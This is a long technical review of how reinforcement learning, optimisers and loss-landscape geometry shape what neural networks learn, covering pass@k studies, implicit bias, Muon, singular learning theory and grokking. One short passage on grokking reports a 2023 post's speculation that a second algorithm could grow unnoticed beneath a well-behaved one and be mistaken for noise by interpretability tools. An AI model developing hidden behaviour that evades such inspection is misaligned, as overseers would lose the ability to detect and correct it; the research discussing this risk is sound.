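pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

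Suppose there are only two problems, and reinforcement learning changes the chances of solving them as follows:

| | Problem A | Problem B | Average, 1 try | Average, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The model trained with reinforcement learning solves more problems than its base model when each gets a single try, but fewer when each gets many. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 tries than its trained version did.

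Many tries also give a model more chances to guess correctly, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest school mathematics problems that the models had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On two competition problems, the trained model's solutions were among those the base model was more likely to produce. Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained models' reasoning abilities came from the base model and remained bounded by it. Training a model on solutions written by a stronger model, by contrast, raised its success at every number of tries.

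### Gains hidden by losses

A model can learn to solve new problems even as its pass@256 falls, because it can lose the ability to solve others. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tracked individual problems in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. During training, the model began to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 tries, but it stopped solving a larger number that the base model had solved.

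They attribute the losses to further training on problems the model can already solve. Training usually samples about eight solutions per problem. If one of the eight is correct, the model's chance of success on each attempt is roughly 1/8, and its chance of at least one success in 256 attempts (pass@256) is 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶, which is almost exactly 1. Further training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it can make the model's solutions less varied. On two difficult benchmarks, the last 15 of 20 passes through the training problems raised average pass@1 only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

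When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems left unsolved after eight tries, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the difficult benchmarks. A related method that gives such problems most of the weight raised pass@256 on the AIME 2025 competition from 53.3% to 63.3%, whereas a standard method lowered it to 46.7%. The competition has 30 problems, so a rise of ten points is only three more problems solved.

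This is a good objection to using the overall decline as evidence that the model learned nothing new, but it doesn't show that new procedures appeared. If the base model solves a problem with probability 0.001 per try, it fails all 256 tries 77% of the time, so it may have been able to solve some of the newly solved problems. If all eight solutions are wrong, training can only make those solutions less likely. The gains may come from correct solutions that the base model already produced, though very rarely.

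### Building new steps from old ones

To tell whether a procedure is new, researchers need to know what was in the earlier training data. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a transformer from scratch on rules for rewriting strings of letters. For example, one rule might replace "ae" with "c" and another might replace "bc" with "a". The string "bae" then becomes "bc" and then "a". The training data contained only single steps like these and their reversals.

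Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for reducing a long string to the right letter in at most 256 tokens. On harder problems, a solution written in single steps was too long to fit. The base model solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels in 1,024 tries. With training, the model learned to solve such problems within 16 tries by writing combined steps, such as reducing "bae" directly to "a". Combined steps became more common than single steps after about 12,500 rounds of training, and the model reused many of them across problems.

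Fine-tuning on the model's own successful solutions worked less well. It trains the model to reproduce every step of a successful solution, including invalid steps that happened to do no harm. The reinforcement learning method compares successes with failures on the same problem. If an invalid step occurs in one of two successes but in five of six failures, the method makes the model less likely to produce that step.

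The base model still mattered, because combined steps appeared reliably only if its training data contained runs of consecutive reductions. The same number of reductions scattered among other steps wasn't enough.

Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar effect when Qwen3-4B, a language model with about 4 billion weights, simplified logical circuits. In seven of nine circuits, the model correctly applied a combined step that training had never required. This is the strongest evidence that reinforcement learning can construct procedures, since the researchers checked every step. However, the base model couldn't solve the problems partly because of the token limit. With more tokens, it might have solved some of them one step at a time, so training added the combined step rather than the ability to solve the problems.

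Results from other experiments on combining skills differ on how much the model needs to have learned beforehand. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a model individual operations on strings and then used reinforcement learning on combinations of them. The model could then combine more operations than it had practised combining, which next-token training on the same data didn't achieve. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning helped the model progress from two-part problems to longer ones only if the model had already seen two-part examples. It brought no improvement when the model had learned only the separate skills. *OMEGA* (2025) found that models trained by reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills usually failed when a problem required two of them together, and that accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that needed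 a new strategy.

How skills are combined matters too. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, represented each Countdown solution as a tree of smaller calculations. Reinforcement learning helped the model with tree shapes it hadn't practised, but some lopsided shapes remained difficult even when they were no deeper than others.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on the base model. If the model can already produce complete solutions within a feasible number of tries, reinforcement learning amplifies them. If it has only the component skills, the difficulty is combining them. If it lacks even those, it has to acquire them first. This dependence explains much of the disagreement, and *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) offers further evidence for it. When a model had first trained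 on worked solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning mostly raised pass@1. Without that stage, it raised pass@32 as well.

Most of this evidence concerns written solutions, and a model can write different steps without changing how it computes each one. Research on the model's internal values is also divided. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that reinforcement learning changes the final output probabilities but not the internal representations of arithmetic errors. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found that training mostly amplified internal features already present in the base model. It also found 13 features linked to reasoning that were undetectable at the first few checkpoints and clearly present at the end, and takes them as evidence of new abilities. But a feature can be inactive while much of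 the circuit behind it is already in the weights, so its appearance doesn't prove that training built a new algorithm.

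## What the optimiser adds

Many settings of the weights can tie for the lowest loss, even when the objective is completely specified. Which one a network reaches depends on its starting weights and the rule that updates them. Researchers call the resulting preference for some solutions over others implicit bias, because no term in the objective expresses it.

### Two weights and one equation

Suppose a model outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has a single training example, with inputs 1 and 2 and target 5. Every pair of weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fits it perfectly. If the loss is half the squared error, its gradient is

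∇L = (w₁ + 2w₂ − 5) × (1, 2)

The bracket is a single number, so every step is along (1, 2). Gradient descent that starts at (0, 0) can therefore reach only multiples of (1, 2), and the only multiple that fits is (1, 2) itself. This is also the fitting pair with the smallest sum of squares, 5, compared with 10 for (3, 1) and 25 for (5, 0). The same argument shows that, for any linear model with more weights than examples, gradient descent from zero with small enough steps ends at the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights.

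A different starting point can lead to different final weights. If gradient descent starts at (2, −1), it ends at (3, 1), because (2, −1) is at right angles to (1, 2) and so no step changes the component of the weights in that direction.

Changing the update rule can also change the result. Adam, a widely used optimiser, divides each weight's average gradient by an estimate of that gradient's usual size. In this example the second weight's gradient is always twice the first's, and the division cancels the factor of two, so both weights move equally, from (0, 0) to about (1.67, 1.67). For the new input (2, 1), gradient descent's solution gives 4 and Adam's gives 5. The change of update rule alone therefore produces a different function, but not a different algorithm, since both models multiply the inputs by the weights and add the results.

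### Wide margins and low rank

When a boundary can separate two classes perfectly, no finite weights minimise cross-entropy, because larger weights can always lower the loss further. Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that the direction of a linear classifier's weights still converges to that of the boundary with the widest margin, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest training example.

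The reason is that the loss on an example at distance d from the boundary is roughly e^(−Rd), where R is the length of the weight vector. With R = 10, an example at distance 1 contributes about 22,000 times as much as one at distance 2. The gradient soon comes almost entirely from the nearest examples, so moving the boundary away from them lowers the loss most. Simon and colleagues cite an extension to networks, such as ReLU networks without offsets, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. For these networks, the margin may be the widest only among nearby solutions.

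A different preference appears when a model multiplies two matrices of weights. Its strength u along one component of the task is then a product of two weights, u = ab. If the target strength is s and the two weights start out equal, gradient descent with tiny steps gives

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

u grows slowly while it is small, and faster when s is larger. If two components have targets of 4 and 1 and both start at 0.0001, then at time 2 the stronger one has reached 3.98 and the weaker one only 0.005. The weaker one reaches 0.94 at about time 6. The model thus learns one component at a time, and its rank, the number of independent components in use, grows step by step.

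The optimiser matters when the data leave gaps. Suppose a two-by-two table has 2s on one diagonal, a 1 in a third place and a missing fourth entry. Any number fits the known entries, but only 4 gives the table a rank of one. Gradient descent from very small weights tends towards 4 because one component can fit the known entries before the other has grown. According to Simon and colleagues, smaller starting weights, more layers, noisier batches and a penalty on large weights strengthen this tendency.

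### Fixed features and new ones

In a nonlinear network, the scale of the starting weights and of the output affects whether training builds new features at all. Consider an output that adds up the values hᵢ of n neurons, each with a sign aᵢ of +1 or −1:

f = (1/√n) Σᵢ aᵢhᵢ

Suppose training has to change the network's output f by 1, where f is the sum of n neurons' contributions divided by √n. If every contribution shifts by δ in the helpful direction, the sum changes by nδ and the output by √n × δ. With 10,000 neurons, a shift of 0.01 each is enough. If the sum is divided by n instead, the output changes only by δ, so each contribution has to shift by about 1.

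Researchers call training with tiny shifts lazy and training with large shifts rich. A lazy network stays close to a linear approximation around its starting weights θ₀:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

The gradient at θ₀ acts as a fixed list of features of the input x, and training only adjusts how much each feature counts. This makes lazy training equivalent to kernel regression, the method that Turnbull and Simon used to study in-context learning without circuits.

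Simon and colleagues illustrate the difference with a network of 200 ReLU neurons trained to match a network of three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its weights grew considerably and clustered around the directions of the three neurons. The weights hardly moved when the multiplier was 30, although the loss still fell.

A lazy network can therefore learn a new function, but its later layers receive almost the same intermediate values as before training. If it didn't compute a running parity at the start, lazy training can't make it do so. Rich training can produce new intermediate results but doesn't guarantee them, because the hidden values may only rotate. Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning a language model is nearly lazy, which would mean it mostly reuses features from earlier training.

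### The learning rate as a limit on curvature

The learning rate η affects the path of training as well as its speed. On a simple bowl-shaped loss, L = ½Sx², each gradient descent step multiplies x by 1 − ηS. With η = 0.01 and a curvature S of 190, the factor is −0.9, so x switches sign at every step but shrinks. With S = 210, the factor is −1.1, and x grows in size by 10% at every step. x shrinks only if S is below 2/η, which is 200 here.

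In neural networks the sharpness, the curvature in the steepest direction, tends to rise during training until it reaches this limit. The weights then start to oscillate and the loss goes up for a while, but training usually recovers. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, explain why by expanding the gradient around the average position w̄ of the oscillating weights. If the weights are a distance x from w̄ in the steepest direction u, the gradient is approximately

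∇L(w̄) + xSu + ½x²∇S

As x alternates between positive and negative, the middle term averages out. The last term doesn't, because x² is never negative. On average, oscillating weights therefore also move towards lower sharpness, which ends the oscillation. The smoothed path follows

dw/dt = −η (∇L + ½σ²∇S)

where σ² is the average of x². While the sharpness is below the limit, σ² is zero and the path simply follows the gradient. Once the sharpness would rise above 2/η, only one value of σ² holds it there, so the researchers don't have to fit it to the data. When several directions oscillate at once, a matrix takes the place of σ².

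In this equation, the learning rate multiplies the speed and sets the highest sharpness the path can have. Doubling η from 0.01 to 0.02 doubles the speed and lowers the maximum sharpness from 200 to 100, which restricts training to a smaller region.

Cohen and colleagues tested the equation on six architectures, including convolutional networks, transformers and Mamba, using small image and sorting tasks. It generally predicted the weights and the networks' outputs well over long stretches of training. Without the curvature term, the outputs followed a different course, so the term affects the function during training as well as the weights. The predictions were less accurate at high learning rates and with ReLU, and usually less accurate for cross-entropy than for squared error. The equation covers only training on the full dataset without momentum (averaging gradients over steps).

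The theory treats the loss as a black box, and its equation doesn't identify the algorithm a network learns. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the theory doesn't explain how the penalty affects what the network learns. The next section discusses the separate question of whether flatter solutions generalise better.

### Weight decay

Many training runs also shrink every weight slightly at each step:

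θ(t+1) = (1 − ηλ) θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

The constant λ sets the strength of this weight decay. In the two-weight example, gradient descent from (2, −1) ended at (3, 1) because it never changed the part of the weights along (2, −1). With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, weight decay halves that part about every 700 steps, and the weights drift to almost exactly (1, 2). With very weak decay and very long training, training first fits the network to the data and then shrinks the weights while keeping the fit.

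Weight decay can also favour one algorithm over another that gives the same answers. One hidden layer can compute parity with a lookup table, using one neuron for each input whose parity is 1. It can instead count the ones and fold the total s back and forth between 0 and 1. For three bits, the folding is

ReLU(s) − 2 ReLU(s − 1) + 2 ReLU(s − 2)

which gives 0, 1, 0 and 1 for totals of 0, 1, 2 and 3. Both methods are exact, but the sums of their squared weights, including offsets, differ. These are the smallest sums that rescaling the neurons in each version can achieve:

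| Number of bits | Lookup table | Counting |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15.7 | 22.0 |
| 5 | 91.5 | 59.6 |
| 10 | 5,331 | 226 |

Weight decay favours the table for three bits and counting for five or more. But a lower penalty doesn't guarantee that training can get from one method to the other, and a network might find a version of either with a smaller penalty.

### The case for optimisers as a source of bias

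*Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers judge optimisers too much by speed. It traces the habit to convex problems, which have bowl-shaped losses and on which every good optimiser should reach the same minimum. Neural networks have many minima, so different optimisers can end at different kinds of solution. The number of minima seems to matter more than whether the loss is convex, since Adam and gradient descent end at different solutions even on the two-weight problem, which is convex.

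They also argue that the functions an architecture can represent are a poor guide to what it will learn. For example, recurrent networks can in principle run any computer program, but gradients can fade as they pass back through many steps, so training may never find some of these programs.

Pascanu and colleagues trained small networks on three versions of the handwritten-digit task, one after another, each with the pixels in a different order. They compared SGD and AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, with Shampoo, which also accounts for how changing one weight affects the gradients of others. They started every network from the same weights and tuned the settings separately for each optimiser. After the third task, the network trained with Shampoo had the highest average accuracy across the three tasks, because it had forgotten less. Its hidden values also occupied fewer dimensions.

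In a second experiment, a network learned two digits at a time. With Adam it ended up accurate only on the last pair, while with Shampoo it kept some of its accuracy on earlier pairs and its hidden values for different digits overlapped less. These differences in retention and in the geometry of the hidden values don't show that the two networks process a digit by different steps.

Another of their examples concerns sparsity, the share of weights that are close to zero. Suppose an optimiser multiplies each update by the size of the weight. With equal gradients, a weight of 0.01 then moves a hundredth as far as a weight of 1. Small weights therefore tend to stay small, and researchers can delete many of them afterwards. An existing method, Powerpropagation, gets this effect by replacing each weight with a power of another number. The two approaches are equivalent for small steps.

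Pascanu and colleagues discuss this equivalence as an objection to their own position, because it suggests that a change to the model could replace any change to the optimiser. They answer that one change may be much easier than the other, especially in a large model that already exists. The equivalence also complicates attributing a learned algorithm to its causes, because the same bias can count as part of the architecture or the optimiser, depending on how a researcher writes the model down.

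### Similar accuracy from different weights

The main objection to this position is that networks trained with many different optimisers generalise about equally well. Simon and colleagues list the training algorithm among the choices that often make little difference to performance, and Mingard and colleagues found that several optimisers tend to find much the same functions. These findings are a good reason to doubt that the choice among standard optimisers explains why networks generalise at all. They are much weaker evidence about whether the optimiser affects which algorithm a network learns, because a network that uses a lookup table can be as accurate as one that counts.

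*Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape* (Yu and Morozov, 2026) gives an example of equal performance with different weights. Yu and Morozov trained four small networks on handwritten digits with SGD and with L-BFGS, which estimates the curvature of the loss from recent gradients and uses it to choose its direction. For each method and architecture, they trained from 75 random starts and kept the 48 runs with the lowest training loss.

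L-BFGS and SGD performed similarly when each run was stopped at its best test loss. But the L-BFGS solutions were further apart than the SGD solutions, with higher loss barriers between them. With longer training, L-BFGS reached much lower training losses than SGD and overfitted.

This shows only that the weights differ. Reordering the neurons in a layer can make two networks' weights very different without changing any step of the computation. The optimisers also differed in more than their use of curvature, since SGD used batches of 64 images and L-BFGS used the whole training set. Neither this comparison nor the earlier ones with gradient-free searches examined the networks' internal steps.

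### Muon and the order of learning

Muon, an optimiser from 2024 that developers now use for some large language models, changes the order in which a network learns. It treats the gradient of each weight matrix as a whole and writes it as

G = UΣVᵀ

where U and V contain directions and Σ lists the strength of the gradient along each. Muon then uses UVᵀ as the update, which gives every direction the same strength. In practice it approximates this step and also averages gradients over time.

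In the example with target strengths of 4 and 1, each of the two weights behind a component now grows at a constant rate. Each component's strength starts near zero and is about t² at time t. The model therefore no longer learns the stronger component first. Both components reach 1 at time 1, which completes the weaker one, and the stronger one reaches 4 at time 2.

Muon also changes what weight decay does. With learning rate η and weight decay λ, each step multiplies a weight matrix by 1 − ηλ and adds an update that can stretch any input by at most a factor of η. In the long run, the matrix therefore can't stretch any input by more than a factor of 1/λ. Ordinary gradient descent with weight decay instead penalises the sum of the squared weights.

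Learning everything at once can produce more useful features. In *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two image networks with Muon, Adam and SGD, and two language models of 124 and 354 million weights with Muon and Adam. The networks trained with Muon did better on corrupted images and text and adapted better to new tasks. Their hidden values also had a higher effective rank, meaning that they spread more evenly over many directions.

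Pascanu and colleagues had associated Shampoo's advantage with a lower effective rank. Yet Shampoo is closely related to Muon and, without its running averages, makes the same update, UVᵀ. The networks and tasks differed too much for the two results to contradict each other, but the comparison shows that rank alone is a poor guide to a solution's quality. Neither experiment identified a circuit.

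In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) looked for tasks on which learning everything at once is harmful. In one, each training image contained a handwritten digit and a single bright pixel whose position also gave away the label. The network trained with SGD relied on the digit for longer, while the one trained with Muon ended up relying more on the pixel. But when the researchers made the pixel bright enough, the Muon network became the better of the two at recognising digits in images without the pixel. The optimiser's effect therefore depends on which feature is strongest in the data.

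A second task tested whether networks find a shared structure. The network translates the numbers 1 to 4 from seven input formats into seven output channels. Each input format and each output channel has its own matrix, but all share one hidden layer. Training covered only 14 of the 49 combinations. Networks trained with SGD and with a simplified version of Muon both fitted these perfectly, but only the SGD network gave the right answers for the other 35.

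The SGD network's hidden layer had an effective rank of about four, which is the rank a shared code for the four numbers needs. The other network's rank was much higher, and Dragutinović and colleagues infer that it had memorised each trained combination separately. Because this network is linear, its matrices describe its computation completely. These results are probably the best evidence that changing only the optimiser can change a network's intermediate steps, although they come from measuring rank and outputs rather than from swapping intermediate values.

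A similar difference appeared in two-layer transformers with two attention heads per layer. They learned to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3. With a step of 2, for example, a sequence goes 1, 3, 5, 7, 1. They were then tested on a step of −2, which never occurred in training. The transformer trained with SGD handled it nearly as well as a step of 2, but the one trained with Muon did poorly. The SGD network relied more on one head, while the Muon network used its heads more equally.

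Introducing the training data in stages didn't help Muon, but making the weights learn in stages did. Since the optimiser stayed the same, this supports the idea that the order of learning matters. However, the attention weights show only how the heads share the work, and the researchers didn't trace how either transformer computes the next number. This task and the translation task both used squared error, so the results may not apply to language models trained with cross-entropy.

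## What loss-landscape geometry explains and what it leaves out

An optimiser moves over the loss landscape, the surface formed by plotting the training loss against all the weights. Researchers have long suspected that the shape of this surface explains which solutions training finds and why they work on new inputs. The shape predicts a good deal about how training proceeds, but inferring which algorithm a network has learned from it is much harder.

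### Flatness and rescaling

According to an idea from the 1990s, networks generalise better when training ends at a flat minimum, where the loss rises slowly in every direction. The test loss surface differs slightly from the training loss surface, so its minimum usually lies a short distance from the trained weights. If that distance is 0.1 and the curvature is 2, the test loss at the trained weights is ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 0.01 above its minimum, compared with 0.5 if the curvature is 100.

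The standard objection is that the curvature can change while the network's behaviour stays the same. Take a network with a single ReLU neuron, whose output on an input x is w₂ ReLU(w₁x), and one training example with input 1 and target 1. For positive w₁, the loss is

½(w₁w₂ − 1)²

The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both give zero loss. The two networks give the same output for every input and carry out the same steps, except that the hidden value is ten times as large in the second. Yet the sharpness at a minimum of this loss is w₁² + w₂², which is 2 for the first network and about 100 for the second.

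In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) note that many measures of flatness have this problem and that attempts to fix them have had limited success. Flatness may still be informative when researchers compare networks with similarly scaled weights. It also affects where training can end. With a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent can settle only where the sharpness is below 20, so it can end at (1, 1) but not at (10, 0.1). Simon and colleagues list as an open question why this restriction sometimes improves generalisation.

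### Volume instead of curvature

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, measures volume instead. Take all the weights near a solution whose loss is at most ε above the minimum, then make ε smaller. The volume of these weights shrinks roughly as

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. Two simple losses show how it differs from the number of weights. The table gives the area where each loss is below ε, within the square from −1 to 1 on both axes.

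| ε | Area for w₁² + w₂² | Area for w₁²w₂² |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 0.031 | 1.32 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.00031 | 0.22 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.0000031 | 0.032 |

The first region is a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. The second is a cross along the two axes, with an area of 4√ε (1 + ½ ln(1/ε)). Apart from the slowly changing logarithm, its area shrinks as √ε, so λ is ½. The first loss is low only if both weights are close to zero, while the second is low if either one is.

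If the data pin down all d of a model's weights, λ is d/2. Each direction in which the loss rises quadratically contributes ½. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) explain in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* that a direction in which the loss rises as a fourth power contributes only ¼, and an unused direction contributes nothing. Curvature is zero in both of these last two cases, so it can't distinguish them. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) make the same criticism of standard measures based on second derivatives.

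Rescaling also leaves the learning coefficient λ unchanged. The low-loss weights of the one-neuron network form a strip along the curve w₁w₂ = 1 near both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). The strip is about seven times narrower at the second point, but its width halves at both points when ε falls to a quarter, so λ is ½ in each case.

### What the coefficient predicts

The theory's main results are about Bayesian learning, which starts from a prior probability for every setting of the weights and updates it on n training examples. A region of weights ends up with a probability proportional to e^(−F), where F is its free energy:

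F ≈ nL + λ ln n

Here L is the average loss per example at the region's best point. Regions with lower free energy are more probable. Suppose solution B fits the data better than solution A but has a higher learning coefficient.

| | Solution A | Solution B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss L | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Learning coefficient λ | 10 | 15 |
| Free energy with 1,000 examples | 89 | 114 |
| Free energy with 10,000 examples | 292 | 238 |

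The learner selects A with little data and switches to B at about 4,200 examples. This resembles the trade-off between loss and complexity that Wurgaft and colleagues fitted to recall and in-context learning. If the two losses were equal, the learner would select whichever had the lower coefficient λ at any large n. With 1,000 examples, a difference of 2 in λ gives odds of about a million to one in favour of the lower value, ignoring the smaller terms that the formula leaves out.

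The coefficient can thus rank two solutions, but it can't identify either. Cullen and colleagues derived it for modular addition in networks with one hidden layer, whose neurons square their inputs. With K neurons and modulus p, it is

λ = K(3p − 1)/2

as long as K isn't too large. Each neuron has 2p incoming and p outgoing weights, and one combination of them only rescales the neuron without changing the output. For p = 59, every neuron adds 88 to λ, and ten neurons give 880. The formula doesn't depend on what the neurons compute. It assumes that no special relationships hold among their weights, and solutions with such relationships can have a lower coefficient, so λ does respond to some kinds of structure. But in general it measures how tightly the data constrain the weights, and different algorithms can be equally constrained.

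### The timing of grokking

Grokking is the best-known case in which a network seems to move from one solution to another. In the standard example, a transformer learns addition modulo 113 from about 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon gets all the training pairs right while doing no better than chance on the held-out pairs. After much more training, its accuracy on the held-out pairs rises to nearly 100% within a few thousand steps.

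When Neel Nanda and colleagues examined the weights in 2023, they found that the trigonometric circuit began to form near the start of training, while memorisation still determined almost all the answers. The circuit then improved gradually, and the memorised part disappeared late in training. This differs from a picture of the loss landscape with two basins, or valleys, in which the network first descends into the basin for memorisation and moves along its floor until it reaches, by chance, the basin for the general algorithm.

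A gradual change inside the network can produce a sudden change in accuracy. Suppose that on a held-out pair, the memorised part adds 5 points to the score of a wrong answer and the general circuit adds g points to the right one. As g grows steadily from 0 to 10, the network answers wrongly until g passes 5 and correctly after that. On a training pair, the memorised part adds to the right answer's score, so the network answers correctly throughout.

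A 2023 post, *Visible loss landscape basins don’t correspond to distinct algorithms*, concludes from this that the picture of two basins is misleading. It suggests thinking of the loss as the sum of two basins, one for each algorithm, with gradient descent moving down both at once. For example, let a measure progress on memorisation and b progress on the general algorithm, with

L = 100(a − 1)² + (b − 1)²

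When training starts from a = b = 0 with a learning rate of 0.004, the loss falls by 99% in ten steps, almost entirely because of a. In those ten steps b covers about 8% of the distance to its target, and it needs over 370 steps to cover 95%. Both weights move towards their targets from the first step, but a plot of the loss would show only the descent caused by a. On this view, the visible basin corresponds to whichever algorithm currently affects the loss most.

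The post cautions that this may not apply to large language models, which, unlike the grokking network, don't have far more weights than they need. It also speculates about AI safety. If a second algorithm can develop unnoticed beneath the dominant one, giving a well-behaved algorithm a large basin may not keep a network there, and researchers using interpretability tools could mistake the second algorithm's early stages for noise.

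### A stricter definition of a basin

One commenter replied that the post defines a basin too loosely. On a strict definition, two settings of the weights are in the same basin only if internal symmetries relate them, so that they share intermediate representations as well as outputs. Under this definition, every new piece of circuitry moves the network into another basin, and a network that groks passes through dozens of them.

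This restores the link between basins and algorithms, but only by including the algorithm in the definition of a basin. Researchers would have to find the circuits before they could identify the basins, so the basins couldn't help them find the circuits. The two sides agree about what happens inside the network and disagree mostly about how to define "basin".

The evidence from paths between trained networks is more informative. To test for a linear path, researchers mix the weights of networks A and B in varying proportions t,

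θ(t) = (1 − t)θ_A + tθ_B

and check whether the loss stays low all the way from t = 0 to t = 1. In one study that commenters discussed, networks that relied on different mechanisms could be joined by a curved low-loss path but not by a straight one, even after the researchers reordered the neurons to match. A second study suggests that networks joined by a straight low-loss path generalise in similar ways.

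However, a barrier on the straight path doesn't prove that two algorithms differ. Halfway between (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), the one-neuron network has weights (5.5, 0.55) and a loss of about 2, although both ends run the same algorithm. The curve w₁w₂ = 1 joins them at zero loss. Researchers therefore have to remove differences in scale as well as order before they interpret a barrier. Inferring a shared algorithm from a straight low-loss path seems safer, but it rests on experiments rather than a general theorem.

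Neither definition of a basin predicts when a network will grok. Cullen and colleagues treat the timing as a separate question from which solution is preferable. In their account, the general solution has a lower learning coefficient, λ, than the memorising one, so a Bayesian learner with enough data favours it. But the n in the free energy is the number of examples, not training steps, and it stays fixed during grokking. The delay depends on the optimiser, such as how slowly weight decay acts. Cullen and colleagues did find that estimates of λ from the training data alone tracked the onset of generalisation.

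### Skalse's criticism

Joar Skalse argued in 2023 that singular learning theory doesn't explain why neural networks generalise. The theory shows that a Bayesian learner comes to favour solutions with low learning coefficients. To conclude that it favours simple functions, we also have to assume that simple functions have low coefficients. Whether they do depends on the parameter-function map.

Skalse's example was a polynomial with 15 weights, in which the coefficient of x⁴ is a single weight and the constant term is a product of five. Skalse argued that this model prefers x⁴ to the constant function 1, because more of its weights can then vary freely. In fact the volume law gives λ = 2.5 for both functions when the data determine all the coefficients, and the preference for x⁴ comes only from a smaller term in the free energy. But a model with two weights makes the same point more clearly.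 Write a straight line as

f(x) = a + b³x

For the constant function 1, b must be zero. Near b = 0 the loss rises as b⁶, which contributes 1/6 to λ, so λ is ½ + 1/6 = ⅔. For the function f(x) = x, each weight contributes ½, so λ is 1. If we write the line as a³ + bx instead, the two values of λ swap. The two models can express the same functions and differ only in how their weights map to functions.

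Skalse thinks simple functions probably do have low coefficients in neural networks. But the assumption that the parameter-function map favours simple functions already explains generalisation, and the rest of the theory adds nothing to the explanation.

Skalse also doubted that the most degenerate points dominate in practice. For the loss w₁²w₂², the share of the area with loss below ε that lies near the origin approaches 100% as ε shrinks, though very slowly. For min(|w₁|, |w₂|), which is also zero on both axes, a square reaching 0.1 in each direction from the origin contains only about 10% of that area, however small ε is. The theorems don't cover this second loss because they require a smooth loss, which ReLU networks also lack.

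### Replies from the theory's defenders

Daniel Murfet, who works on singular learning theory, agreed that λ measures how hard a function is to represent with a particular model, not the complexity of the function in itself. Another defender pointed out that the length of the shortest program also depends on the choice of programming language.

The more substantial reply is that neural networks differ from Skalse's polynomial. A ReLU network with one input computes a function made of straight pieces. If two neighbouring pieces line up, the network can move the point where they meet without changing the function. Simpler functions leave more of this freedom, and spare neurons add to it, much as in the argument of Buzaglo and colleagues about small networks inside large ones. This makes the link between simplicity and low coefficients plausible for neural networks, but the explanation relies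 on the parameter-function map, as Skalse said it would have to.

Another objection is that the free energy formula omits terms such as the prior probability of the region, which doesn't grow with n but can differ enormously between solutions. Suppose the prior makes one solution's free energy lower by 20 units, but the other solution's λ is smaller by 2. The second solution has the lower total free energy only when 2 ln n exceeds 20, which takes about 22,000 examples. Critics suspect that large networks usually generalise before the λ term outweighs the omitted ones. Defenders answer that physicists and statisticians often use such approximations successfully outside the limit in which they are exact, and that researchers have to find out by experiment where they work.

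In a 2026 discussion, one defender conceded that the theory doesn't by itself explain why SGD generalises in very large networks. It shows that Bayesian learning with such networks need not generalise badly. But SGD isn't Bayesian learning, and a proof that good generalisation is possible doesn't explain why it happens. The defender expects that Bayesian probabilities will turn out to govern much of what SGD does. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) describes the link between Bayesian learning and SGD as a hypothesis with some support.

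### Finding stages in training

The best case for geometry comes from measurements on transformers. Researchers can't calculate λ exactly for these networks, so they estimate it. Starting from the trained weights, a program takes many small gradient steps with added noise, while a weak pull keeps it near the starting point. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the weights visited − loss at the starting point)

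where β sets how strongly the program favours low loss. If many nearby weights work equally well, the program finds low losses easily and the estimate is small.

Hoogland and colleagues tracked this estimate throughout the training of a two-layer transformer with about three million weights and no MLP layers. They marked a boundary wherever the estimate briefly stopped rising or falling, which divided the run into five stages. Then they measured the network's behaviour in each stage. In the first stage it learned which tokens tend to follow each other, and in the second it learned common longer phrases. Previous-token heads began to form in the third stage and induction heads in the fourth, when the network also became better at in-context learning.

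They repeated the experiment with a transformer of about 50,000 weights that learned linear regression from examples in its input. The estimates separated a stage when the transformer ignored the examples, a stage when it learned to use them, and a later period when it specialised in the kind of data it was trained on. Statistics based on curvature showed no such clear boundaries. Training from other random starts gave similar stages for both networks.

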